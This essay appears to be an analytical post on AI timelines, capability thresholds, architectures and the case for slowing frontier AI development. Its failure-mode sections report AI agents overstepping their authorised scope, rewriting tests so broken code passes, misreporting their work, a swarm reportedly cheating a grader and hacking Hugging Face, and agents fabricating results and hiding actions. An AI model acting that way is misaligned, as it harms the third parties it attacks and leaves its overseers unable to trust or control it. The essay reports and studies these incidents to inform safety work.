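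The threshold for transformative AI depends on the size of AI's effect, so none of this changes it. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from a distance and plan for poor visibility, but once the mist begins to thicken around them, they can't say exactly when they entered it. For planning, he prefers to ask when AI could take over if it were misaligned, make half of all people permanently unemployable, or double the pace of technological progress.

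### How wording moves the forecast date

The definition a survey uses can change its forecast by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. In response to a separate question, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116.

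The 69-year difference is hard to justify, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps researchers took "task" to mean a separate piece of work with a clear result, and "occupation" to include everything else a job involves, even the parts nobody writes down. They may therefore have imagined machines with different capabilities when answering the two questions.

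The choice between words such as "most" and "every" can also change the date by many years if capabilities are uneven. Suppose work consists of ten equally valuable tasks, and AI masters one each year from 2027. It can do most of them (six) in 2032 and all of them in 2036. If the last task takes 20 years longer than expected, the date for "every task" moves to 2056, but the date for "most tasks" stays at 2032. If capabilities were even, AI would reach the required level on all ten tasks at about the same time, and the choice of word would hardly matter.

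The forecasts that Ord collects describe different capabilities as well as different dates. Kokotajlo's median is 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's is 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and the economist Ege Erdil's is 2045 for the full automation of remote work. These dates don't show how much the three would disagree about the same capability.

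Repeating a question with the same wording removes this problem. In 2022, Grace and colleagues had also asked about every task, and Ord estimates that the expected wait shortened by about 30% within a year. Something other than the definition must have caused that change.

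## Different architectures at different dates

How developers build an AI system determines many of its strengths and weaknesses. Almost all the leading systems of 2026 are language models. A system with a different architecture (its basic design and way of learning) might need a different level of ability to transform the world. The later transformative AI arrives, the more likely it is to have a different architecture.

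### The date as evidence about the design

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critique of Bio Anchors, Yudkowsky (2021) linked AGI's design to its arrival date. He wrote that if AGI arrived in 2025, its makers might use a method that some researchers already knew, but if it arrived in 2040, they would use one that Cotra and her colleagues did not know how to carry out. Forecasters now divide in much the same way. According to Astral Codex Ten's review of Bio Anchors, the people who still expect AGI after the 2040s are those who think current methods will fail.

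Suppose there is an even chance that language models can become transformative with more computing power and further training. If they can, transformative AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 5% chance of arriving between 2045 and 2055. If they can't, and developers need another method, those chances are 10% and 20%. It would then be about 88% likely that language models were good enough if transformative AI arrived by 2035, and 20% likely if it arrived between 2045 and 2055.

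This is evidential dependence, because the date does not affect whether language models can lead to transformative AI. But waiting also has a causal effect, because it gives researchers time to find other methods, even if language models would eventually have worked. A pause could strengthen this effect if it restricted only the largest training runs, since researchers could keep testing new methods on small models. Steven Byrnes (2025) worries about something similar in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks that small experiments of this kind are the real path to AGI, and that campaigns against language models may help the researchers running these experiments to present their work as the safer alternative.

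In *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, Convergence Analysis describes seven routes to transformative AI by 2035. On one, developers keep improving current methods by adding computing power. On another, they run short of a resource such as money until AI earns enough to pay for more computers. On three more, AI automates AI research, which may sustain progress after scaling stalls, speed it up after scaling stalls, or speed it up while scaling continues. Only the last two depend mainly on a new approach to building AI.

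The report gives no probabilities for the routes, so a count of five against two doesn't imply odds of five to two. Its author tried to build a forecasting model but dropped it when small changes in the inputs changed the results wildly. The routes can also overlap, since language models that automate AI research might invent a different architecture that then transforms the world. An early date is therefore better evidence about which systems developers started with than about which architecture transformed the world.

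In 2016, Christiano used the link between date and design to argue that safety researchers should plan around existing methods. He called AGI "prosaic" if people could build it without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, and thought there was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that they would. He thought prosaic AGI was much more likely if powerful AI came within 15 years. He also guessed that an hour of safety research mattered perhaps ten times as much in that case, since fewer people would have worked on the problem by then.

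For example, suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and that AGI is prosaic in 80% of early cases and 20% of late ones. The overall probability of prosaic AGI is then 50%. If research hours count ten times as much in the early cases, prosaic AGI accounts for about 75% of the total weight. Christiano also expected much of the work to carry over to other designs, because they would probably reuse some of the same techniques. Researchers can also start on a concrete design now, which is much harder to do for a design nobody has thought of.

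### Learning on the job

According to Convergence Analysis, one advantage of the term "transformative AI" is that it does not refer to any specific form of AI. But the ability a system needs can still depend on its form, and learning is the clearest example. A person keeps learning for years, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so what it learns at work has to fit into its current session or into notes it can reread.

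Suppose an office job requires 1,000 pieces of knowledge, many of them specific to the firm, and a worker becomes useful after mastering 900. A system that learns 50 a week on the job can start with 300 and become useful after 12 weeks. A system that cannot learn on the job has to start with all 900. If c measures what a system can do on its first day, as most tests do, the threshold is three times as high for the system that cannot learn. If c is a list of abilities that includes speed of learning, both systems qualify, but with very different profiles.

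Keeping up is also harder for the fixed system. If a tenth of what the job requires changes every month, one that began with 950 pieces of knowledge has only 855 that are still current after a month and is no longer good enough. Its developers must retrain it or supply the missing knowledge in some other way.

The fixed system's threshold therefore depends more on the world around it. If the firm writes down 600 of the 1,000 things in documents an AI can search, a system may need to know only 300 beforehand. Twenty years of better record-keeping could lower the threshold for fixed systems a lot while hardly changing it for systems that learn. Deadlines also affect the two differently. Twelve weeks of learning makes little difference if a system has ten years to transform the economy, but learning time would matter if each job took two years to learn and the deadline were also two years.

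Byrnes takes this idea much further. He contrasts three views of what it will take to use AI for a job such as industrial design. Economists think people will have to do research and development to adapt the AI to the work. Those who expect language models to become AGI think other AI systems will do that research and development. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to, because eight billion people share basically one brain design, and any of them who wants to take up industrial design can learn it. Similarly, a person given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at using it within hours.

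If he is right, the slow reorganisation of firms that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise would matter much less for such a system than for a language model. The system would still have to wait for factories and any legal permission it needed.

Developers can partly make up for a lack of continual learning with software like the harness that helped Astra keep track of ARC Prize's games. Better notes might do the same for many office jobs, especially short ones. They are less likely to be enough for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which of a firm's customers are about to leave.

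### Five designs with a trillion times more computing power

How different could transformative systems be? Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that computers suddenly became a trillion times faster in 2016, and asked what people could have built with them by the end of 2020. (An OOM is an order of magnitude.) The largest projects would have used about 1e35 FLOP instead of 1e23. He sketched five:

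- OmegaStar, a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trains on the 30,000 games in the online shop Steam and also learns to predict text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with almost a million times as many parameters as GPT-3. Developers link many calls to it into a kind of bureaucracy, in which some calls divide up a task and others do the parts, and then breed from the bureaucracies that work best.
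- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a virtual world designed to favour intelligence, for instance with machines that dispense food to animals that solve puzzles.
- Skunkworks tries out engineering designs in very detailed simulations, with 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations.
- Neuromorph starts from a brain scan, fills in the missing details with plausible guesses, and searches through ten billion simulated brains for one that learns well.

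Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020 in this scenario, and later lowered it to 80%. Cotra's estimates implied about 50%. He estimated that raising her figure to 80% would move her median date about ten years earlier.

One reader objected that the examples in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* describe how projects would use the computing power but not what they would achieve with it. Another applied the idea behind Neuromorph to a roundworm with 302 neurons. A similar search for a simulated worm would cost about $3, yet the reader had not heard of anyone making one as capable as a real worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to imitate, neuron for neuron, because their genes specify each neuron individually, but he admitted he had not studied the research. The objections are a good reason to doubt his 90%, but a weaker reason to doubt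 that quite different designs could each be enough, since he needs only one of the five to work.

The five would also be good at different things. Skunkworks might design rocket engines, or perhaps molecular machines, without understanding language. Amp(GPT-7) might run an organisation but need somebody else's simulations to design an engine. Skunkworks would score almost nothing on a test of general intelligence, although Kokotajlo thought it could bring several strategically important technologies closer.

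The date affects which of these designs people can build. Better algorithms for training language models make something like Amp(GPT-7) possible sooner, but do little for a brain simulation, which mainly needs more computing power. If growth continued at the rate measured since 2020, by about 2032 the largest training runs would be equivalent to 1e35 FLOP with 2020 methods. Without the improvement in algorithms, they would reach 1e35 FLOP in about 2042, and only if spending could keep growing that fast until then. Language models thus have a lead of about ten years, which is another reason to associate early arrival with them.

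### Whether a forecast can ignore the design

Yudkowsky objected to using the brain as a guide to AI at all. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. He argued that AGI and brains would use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation seems more reasonable only because people know so little about how either would use it.

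Yudkowsky gives the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 1e13 operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky argues that Moravec could extrapolate the hardware trend but did not know how much hardware AGI would need, which depends on how much people understand about building it.

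Bio Anchors accounts for growing knowledge by assuming that algorithms become more efficient over time. Yudkowsky thought this assumption fit the past badly. At the assumed rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using 2006 methods could have matched any 2021 AI with 50 times as much computing power. But in 2006, very deep neural networks did not work. The team that won a Netflix prize in 2007 for predicting film ratings averaged the results of 107 models, because it had no standard way to use much more computation to make one better model. A new method can therefore achieve what the old one could not have achieved with any realistic amount of computation.

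Karnofsky defends Bio Anchors as a way to bound the date of transformative AI rather than predict its design. He argued that by about 2060 developers would be able to afford "absurdly big training runs" and would have had 40 years to find a cheaper approach. He would be mildly surprised if neither had produced transformative AI by then. He put the probability at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

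Karnofsky conceded most of Yudkowsky's point about design, agreeing that transformative AI "almost certainly won't" be developed in the way the model assumes. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy and gradually become broader as developers collected data on how people used them, until some combination of them could automate enough of science. He also said that a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience might make enormous training runs unnecessary, though he saw no particular reason to expect one before about 2036.

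Readers therefore can't assume that a single brain-sized model will arrive on a date taken from Bio Anchors. A combination of narrow systems might need people to fill the gaps between them, and its threshold would depend on how many such people there were. Karnofsky's defence still works for the question he cared about most, which was how seriously to take the possibility of transformative AI this century.

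The bound also fails if the brute-force method would never work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He guessed that if developers only enlarged GPT-3's design, progress would level off at about the ability he expected GPT-4 to have. Language models have since gone far beyond that, but developers also changed how they trained them, so their progress does not show what size alone would have achieved.

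Yudkowsky correctly predicted that researchers would find cheaper methods faster than Cotra assumed. But they did so while still using neural networks and gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its parameters step by step. He had said that even a small change within deep learning could upset Cotra's calculation, and gave the example of "mixture of experts", which combines smaller networks instead of training one big one. He didn't expect that technique to succeed, but developers have since used it in many leading models, including DeepSeek's.

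People still disagree about how soon to expect a bigger change. Yudkowsky thought three decades was enough time for some big shifts in a field with so many researchers. Karnofsky found it strange to be confident that a new approach would dominate by 2040. Neural networks had been a leading contender for most of the history of AI, and he suspected that older methods had changed more often because they were making less progress. The five years since then support Karnofsky's view, though they are a small part of the period in question.

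Bio Anchors is least informative about a late arrival. If 2060 passed without transformative AI, even though developers could afford the brute-force method, the most likely explanation would be that the method doesn't work. Any system that later succeeded would then be one that the model doesn't cover. Cotra similarly thought that her model underestimated the chance of transformative AI by dates such as 2075, because people would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

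### A brain-like method

Byrnes is confident that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which researchers will eventually discover by working out how the brain learns. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units and seems to use much the same learning method throughout. He argues that this design must be fairly simple, because the human genome is small and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets.

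Byrnes guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away, and he expects it to improve very abruptly. He thinks that once the new method does anything that looks impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. For language models, *AI 2027* describes millions of person-years of work to cross the same gap. Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system with human ability and speed. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to build one, and existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies. Such a system might also lack the written reasoning that helps people check what a language model is doing.

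In this scenario, the exact capability threshold hardly matters, because the system would go from far below it to far above it before firms or governments could respond. The jump would be about as abrupt in 2030 as in 2045, because the abruptness comes from the method. The date would still matter, because more chips would be available to run the system later.

The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits, but mentions a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and arguably nuclear chain reactions. His main reply is that the brain works and nobody knows how. That answers the objection but makes his dates harder to defend, because neuroscientists have tried to explain the cortex for decades and his argument doesn't show that they will succeed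 within the next 25 years.

A better objection to Byrnes's claim of abruptness is that, although people learn without reading trillions of words, developers could still train a brain-like AI on that much text or combine it with a language model. Doing so would make early versions useful sooner, and people would see them improve over a longer period. Developers would have strong commercial reasons to try this. His scenario requires either that these approaches don't work or that progress is too fast for anyone to try them.

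LeCun shares Byrnes's view that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. He wants AI to learn how the physical world behaves so that it can predict the results of its actions. His remark that teenagers learn to drive in 20 hours is partly a complaint about how much data current methods need. One reply is that those teenagers have already spent 17 years observing the physical world. More important for this question, a system might not need physical skills to be transformative. If automating AI research is enough, language models could transform the world, or design a system that does, while falling well short of human-level intelligence in LeCun's sense.

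Evidence from 2026 makes language models harder to dismiss as a route to transformative AI, though it doesn't show that they will be enough. Astra needed few moves in ARC Prize's games, which counts against the idea that language models always need vast experience to learn something new. But Astra kept nothing it learned, so continual learning remains largely untested.

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how long people can fail to find an idea, even with a million-dollar prize on offer. Alpöge and Claude proved it the following year. The 167-year wait still supports his point that important ideas can stay hidden. But the proof weakens his claim that language models will help in the search for a new kind of AI only as earlier research tools did, such as Google or the programming library PyTorch. Claude outpaced a mathematician towards the end of the proof, which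 neither of those tools ever did.

If his estimate is right and one graphics card is enough to train a brain-like system, that search would also be easier to automate. AI agents could test thousands of candidate methods without much hardware and keep the ones that learned fastest. They would still need good candidates, and Greenblatt found that AI mostly made small adjustments when he gave it a research problem. A language model might therefore be excellent at refining a new method once somebody had found it, which would shorten the 0 to 30 person-years further.

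For Byrnes, the real test of AGI is whether a system can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. The research agents that R&D World described were already struggling after six days. A language model that ran even a small company alone for a year would be better evidence against Byrnes than another mathematical proof, because it would have to keep learning about its customers and suppliers and from its mistakes.

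## How failure modes and the level of risk vary with the date

Even if the capability threshold were the same in 2028 and 2034, crossing it could be more dangerous in one year than in the other. By 2034 people might understand the systems better, or more reckless people might control them, or the systems might go wrong in different ways. A short formula combines the danger at each date with the chance of arrival at that date:

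total risk = sum over all dates t of P(arrival at t) × P(catastrophe given arrival at t)

P stands for probability. Arrival means that AI crosses the threshold, and a catastrophe might be people permanently losing control of it.

In a simple example, transformative AI arrives in either 2028 or 2034, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it arrives in 2028 and 14% if it arrives in 2034. If the dates are equally likely, the total risk is 17%. A policy that raises the chance of the later date from 50% to 80% cuts the total to 15.2%. If the risk were 17% at both dates, the same policy would leave the total at 17%. If the risk were 20% in 2028 and 26% in 2034, the policy would raise the total from 23% to 24.8%.

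The formula is easy to misuse because a policy that changes the date can also change the risk associated with that date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord writes that if transformative AI arrived within two years, he would bet that a laboratory had recklessly started recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Early arrival would then be a sign of recklessness rather than the source of the danger.

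Suppose the risk at any date is 10% if a careful developer builds transformative AI first and 25% if a reckless one does. If reckless developers account for two-thirds of arrivals in 2028 but only about 27% of those in 2034, the risk is 20% in 2028 and 14% in 2034, as before. If a government then postponed every arrival to 2034 without making anybody more careful, the total risk would stay at 17% instead of falling to 14%, because the reckless developers who would have finished in 2028 would finish in 2034. The delay would reduce the risk only if somebody used the six years to make the systems or their developers safer.

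Early arrival could also be a good sign. It would suggest that language models were enough for transformative AI, and people can read at least some of the reasoning these models write out. A brain-like system might not write out any.

### Ways for a system to go wrong

The risk at a given date depends partly on how the systems of that date tend to fail. Take a company that asks an AI agent to repair a program because it keeps failing a test. The job could go wrong in several ways:

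- The agent is unreliable, so it makes a mistake and the repair doesn't work.
- It exceeds its authorised scope, repairing the program but also rewriting a payment system that nobody had asked it to touch.
- It pursues the score instead of the task, and changes the test so that the broken program passes.
- It deliberately deceives the company, claiming to have repaired the program when it knows that it only changed the test.

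Better systems make fewer mistakes, but that also means they get further when they overstep, cheat or lie.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains that early chat models rarely went wrong by chasing success, because they had mostly learned to predict text, which in practice meant imitating people. Companies then wanted agents that could finish long tasks, so they added training that rewards success at things like coding and hacking. According to the post, this training gives a system goals based on success, which it may pursue in ways its developers never intended.

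If that is right, the kind of failure depends on the training method as well as on ability. An equally capable system from 2040 might have been trained differently and be prone to different failures. Or developers might have learned by then to reward the task itself rather than a proxy for it.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", or giving up before the end of a task, but had become worse at staying within the limits users set. It could carry on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside services when that might be unsafe.

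Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the balance as difficult. An agent has to get past some obstacles to be much use, but if it pushes through all of them, it will eventually bypass one that somebody put there on purpose.

In some tests the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI called this deceptive behaviour, but an inaccurate account is weak evidence of deliberate deception because a system can also misreport its work by mistake. Telling the difference requires knowing why the system gave that account, and OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

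In the best-known failure of 2026, which OpenAI disclosed in July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes around 1,200 agents working together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly. They tried to trick the automated system that marked their answers, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of their research into how to do it. Some agents accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group. The agents were therefore both pursuing the score and acting far outside what they were authorised to do.

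The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that agents had spent two months getting into other systems unnoticed before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation.

Astral Codex Ten lists several mitigating facts. The agents were taking a hacking test, which naturally suggested hacking as a method. OpenAI had turned off some of their usual restraints for it and may have set up the test environment badly. These facts make it harder to infer how the agents would behave in ordinary work. But milder cases were already common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had published 44 incidents in May in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users'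 intentions. Some of the agents had made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

### Whether serious harm comes before the threshold

These failures clearly occur in systems that have not transformed the world, but it is less clear that such systems cause serious harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

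World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the damage would be less than 1% of it. That would be a very serious disaster caused by AI that was not yet transformative. But the damage estimate is a forecast, and it assumes that defences don't improve enough in the meantime to stop the attack.

Cotra, who helped METR investigate the incident, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her impression, since nobody knows how to measure that distance or whether the rest is harder to cover.

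Under an impact definition, a takeover could not come before the threshold. The definition covers changes for the worse as well as for the better, so a system that could seize control of the world would already be transformative. Only smaller disasters could come earlier. The formula for total risk includes only what happens on arrival, so a full account would need a separate term for those disasters.

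Early failures might even lower the risk at the threshold, if people learn from them. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of a model's training. If they succeeded, developers could fix the cause before the same behaviour appeared in a system that could do far more damage.

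METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident fell well short of that. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to one week of the two-month episode, and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described the AI analysis as "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The researchers had not noticed GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

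If transformative AI arrived later, people would have more time to develop better methods of investigation, and perhaps more incidents to learn from. Cotra doubts that they can count on this, because she expects capabilities to advance extremely fast and is not sure there will be another warning before it is too late.

### The case for an early arrival

The obvious reason to expect a later arrival to be safer is that it leaves more time for safety research and for building stronger institutions. Forethought calls its "silent" path, on which superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's, "unusually perilous". Institutions are still weak. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, the American congressman Suhas Subramanyam complained that he couldn't tell whether it was unprecedented, because companies reported such incidents only voluntarily.

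Some people at the leading companies have taken the opposite view. Altman once wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs the argument for this view without fully endorsing it. The essay also grants that if takeoff would be equally slow at either date, a late arrival would be better, since it would add years of preparation with no drawback.

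One argument is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 the leading laboratories were few and all Western, and most acknowledged the dangers, so they could agree to slow down more easily than a larger and more varied group could later. Developing advanced AI also took so much computing power that others could see who was doing it. Waiting might also allow spare hardware to build up, which could make takeoff more abrupt.

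Waiting also allows time for changes unrelated to AI safety. Ord suggests in *Broad Timelines* that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Such a war could slow AI development, but it would also make an agreement between China and the West much harder.

The essay's other main premise is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because during takeoff researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Governments also often write rules only once they can see what they are regulating. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, similarly expected that a slow takeoff could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before it began. It also thought that competitors would have time to catch up, so many groups might end up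 with AGI. It was unsure whether that would be good or bad.

One reader of the essay guessed that pausing for six months now would mean losing three months during takeoff, because some kinds of progress would continue during the pause. If so, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month before it. Another reader thought a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. If both guesses are right, the pause gains six months of pre-takeoff research and loses the equivalent of 30.

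One reader made a more basic reply, that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because companies can bring AGI forward somewhat but the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. The reader imagined two worlds. In the first, the technology makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, so companies that hurry reduce humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, spare hardware matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky, so hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%.

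If both worlds are equally likely, hurrying gives a 25% chance of survival and restraint gives 3%, and hurrying remains better unless the harder world is more than about 98% likely. But this result depends almost entirely on the assumption that hurrying raises the chance of survival in the easier world from 5% to 50%, for which the reader gave no evidence. If hurrying instead lowered that chance, say from 50% to 45%, restraint would be better in both worlds.

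Hurrying also doesn't guarantee that there will be little spare hardware when AGI arrives. If AGI arrived very early, developers could still spend much more on chips.

Events in September 2026 partly tested the claim about coordination. Amodei called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes progress at the frontier mostly to two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. This fits the 2023 argument. But he also reports that Donald Trump refused to slow down and that Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". Having few leading laboratories may have made it easier for their heads to agree, but it did not win either government's support.

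### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei argues for slowing down on the grounds that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. In terms of the formula, he is claiming that the risk at a given level of capability falls as the date gets later.

However, Amodei does not think every year of delay is equally valuable. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception. He compared studying the dangers of AI on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal more about what can go wrong from the models of 2026.

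His argument therefore depends on how long researchers have to study systems close to the critical level, and the arrival date is only a rough proxy for that time. If such systems exist from 2028 and the critical level is reached in 2034, researchers have six years to work on something like the real danger. If progress stalls instead, and a new method goes straight past the critical level in 2034, they have almost no time, although the date is the same.

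Amodei agrees with the 2023 essay that time close to AGI is the most valuable, but his advice differs because he thinks this period has begun. He believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, more testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). This work could plausibly reduce the risk, but he doesn't estimate how much a year of it would achieve.

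Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI carries a "fixed, random probability of disaster". He argued that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and could be very small if they make the right choices. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei never explains why he believes people can build AI safely, or how he would find out if they couldn't.

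Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, is more pessimistic about how much a year or two would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. He doesn't think people will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI helping with the research.

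Amodei and Lifland both think that more time would reduce the risk, but they disagree about how fast it would fall. The numbers here are invented, but Amodei might expect two years of delay to cut a 20% risk to 5%. Lifland might expect the same delay to cut it only to 18%, and think that reaching 5% would take 15 years.

Amodei's proposals would delay AI progress by much less than a year. He suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

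Anthropic has promised to try a waiting period of 14 days. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company maintains it throughout takeoff. In his model, postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continues adds only two or three days of delay.

In the example at the start of this section, the risk fell by one percentage point a year. At that rate, a five-month delay would lower it by about 0.4 points. If the risk fell from 20% to 5% in two years, the same delay would lower it by about three points. Even people who think the proposal is too weak could then reasonably support it, as long as it didn't replace a longer delay.

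The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop rather than slow down. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85. A driver who slows down still reaches the edge eventually, unless the lower speed lets him see it in time to brake. Amodei's plan therefore depends on researchers being able to recognise the critical level before they cross it, and on companies being willing to stop there.

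### Who slows down

Other industry leaders reject a slowdown. In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports the view of Meta's chief executive that competition will push companies to make their models safe. Zuckerberg argues that trust and alignment are becoming what sets AI products apart, and that companies risk heavy liability if their models cause harm. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* quotes Huang, the head of Nvidia, as calling the supposed conflict between speed and safety "a false choice", though he added that a company should stop if it felt its product was out of control.

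If they are right, the risk at the threshold may hardly depend on the date, and a delay would then do little to reduce it. Companies would make each system about as safe as customers and courts demanded before selling it, whether it reached the threshold in 2028 or 2034.

There is some evidence for this. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no law required it to, and Zuckerberg says Meta delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so customers had no chance to reject them for being unsafe.

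Liability also works badly for the largest disasters. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. Amodei and thezvi both want to keep liability, but neither thinks it would be enough without other rules.

A company that slowed down might achieve little by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%. Its staff would probably move to rivals and its suppliers would find other customers, so the leading project might even speed up. The company could also no longer press for a wider agreement.

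In the example with careful and reckless developers, if all the careful ones stop, arrival might come slightly later, but the total risk rises from 17% to 25% because a reckless developer is then certain to get there first. Astral Codex Ten therefore prefers that companies say publicly that they would slow down if all their competitors did, and lobby governments to arrange a coordinated slowdown.

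The same problem arises between countries. Amodei wants democratic countries to set limits together and then seek agreement with China, while keeping advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake them. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. His plan could provide far more time than Amodei's waiting periods, but it depends on the United States noticing soon enough if China doesn't slow down.
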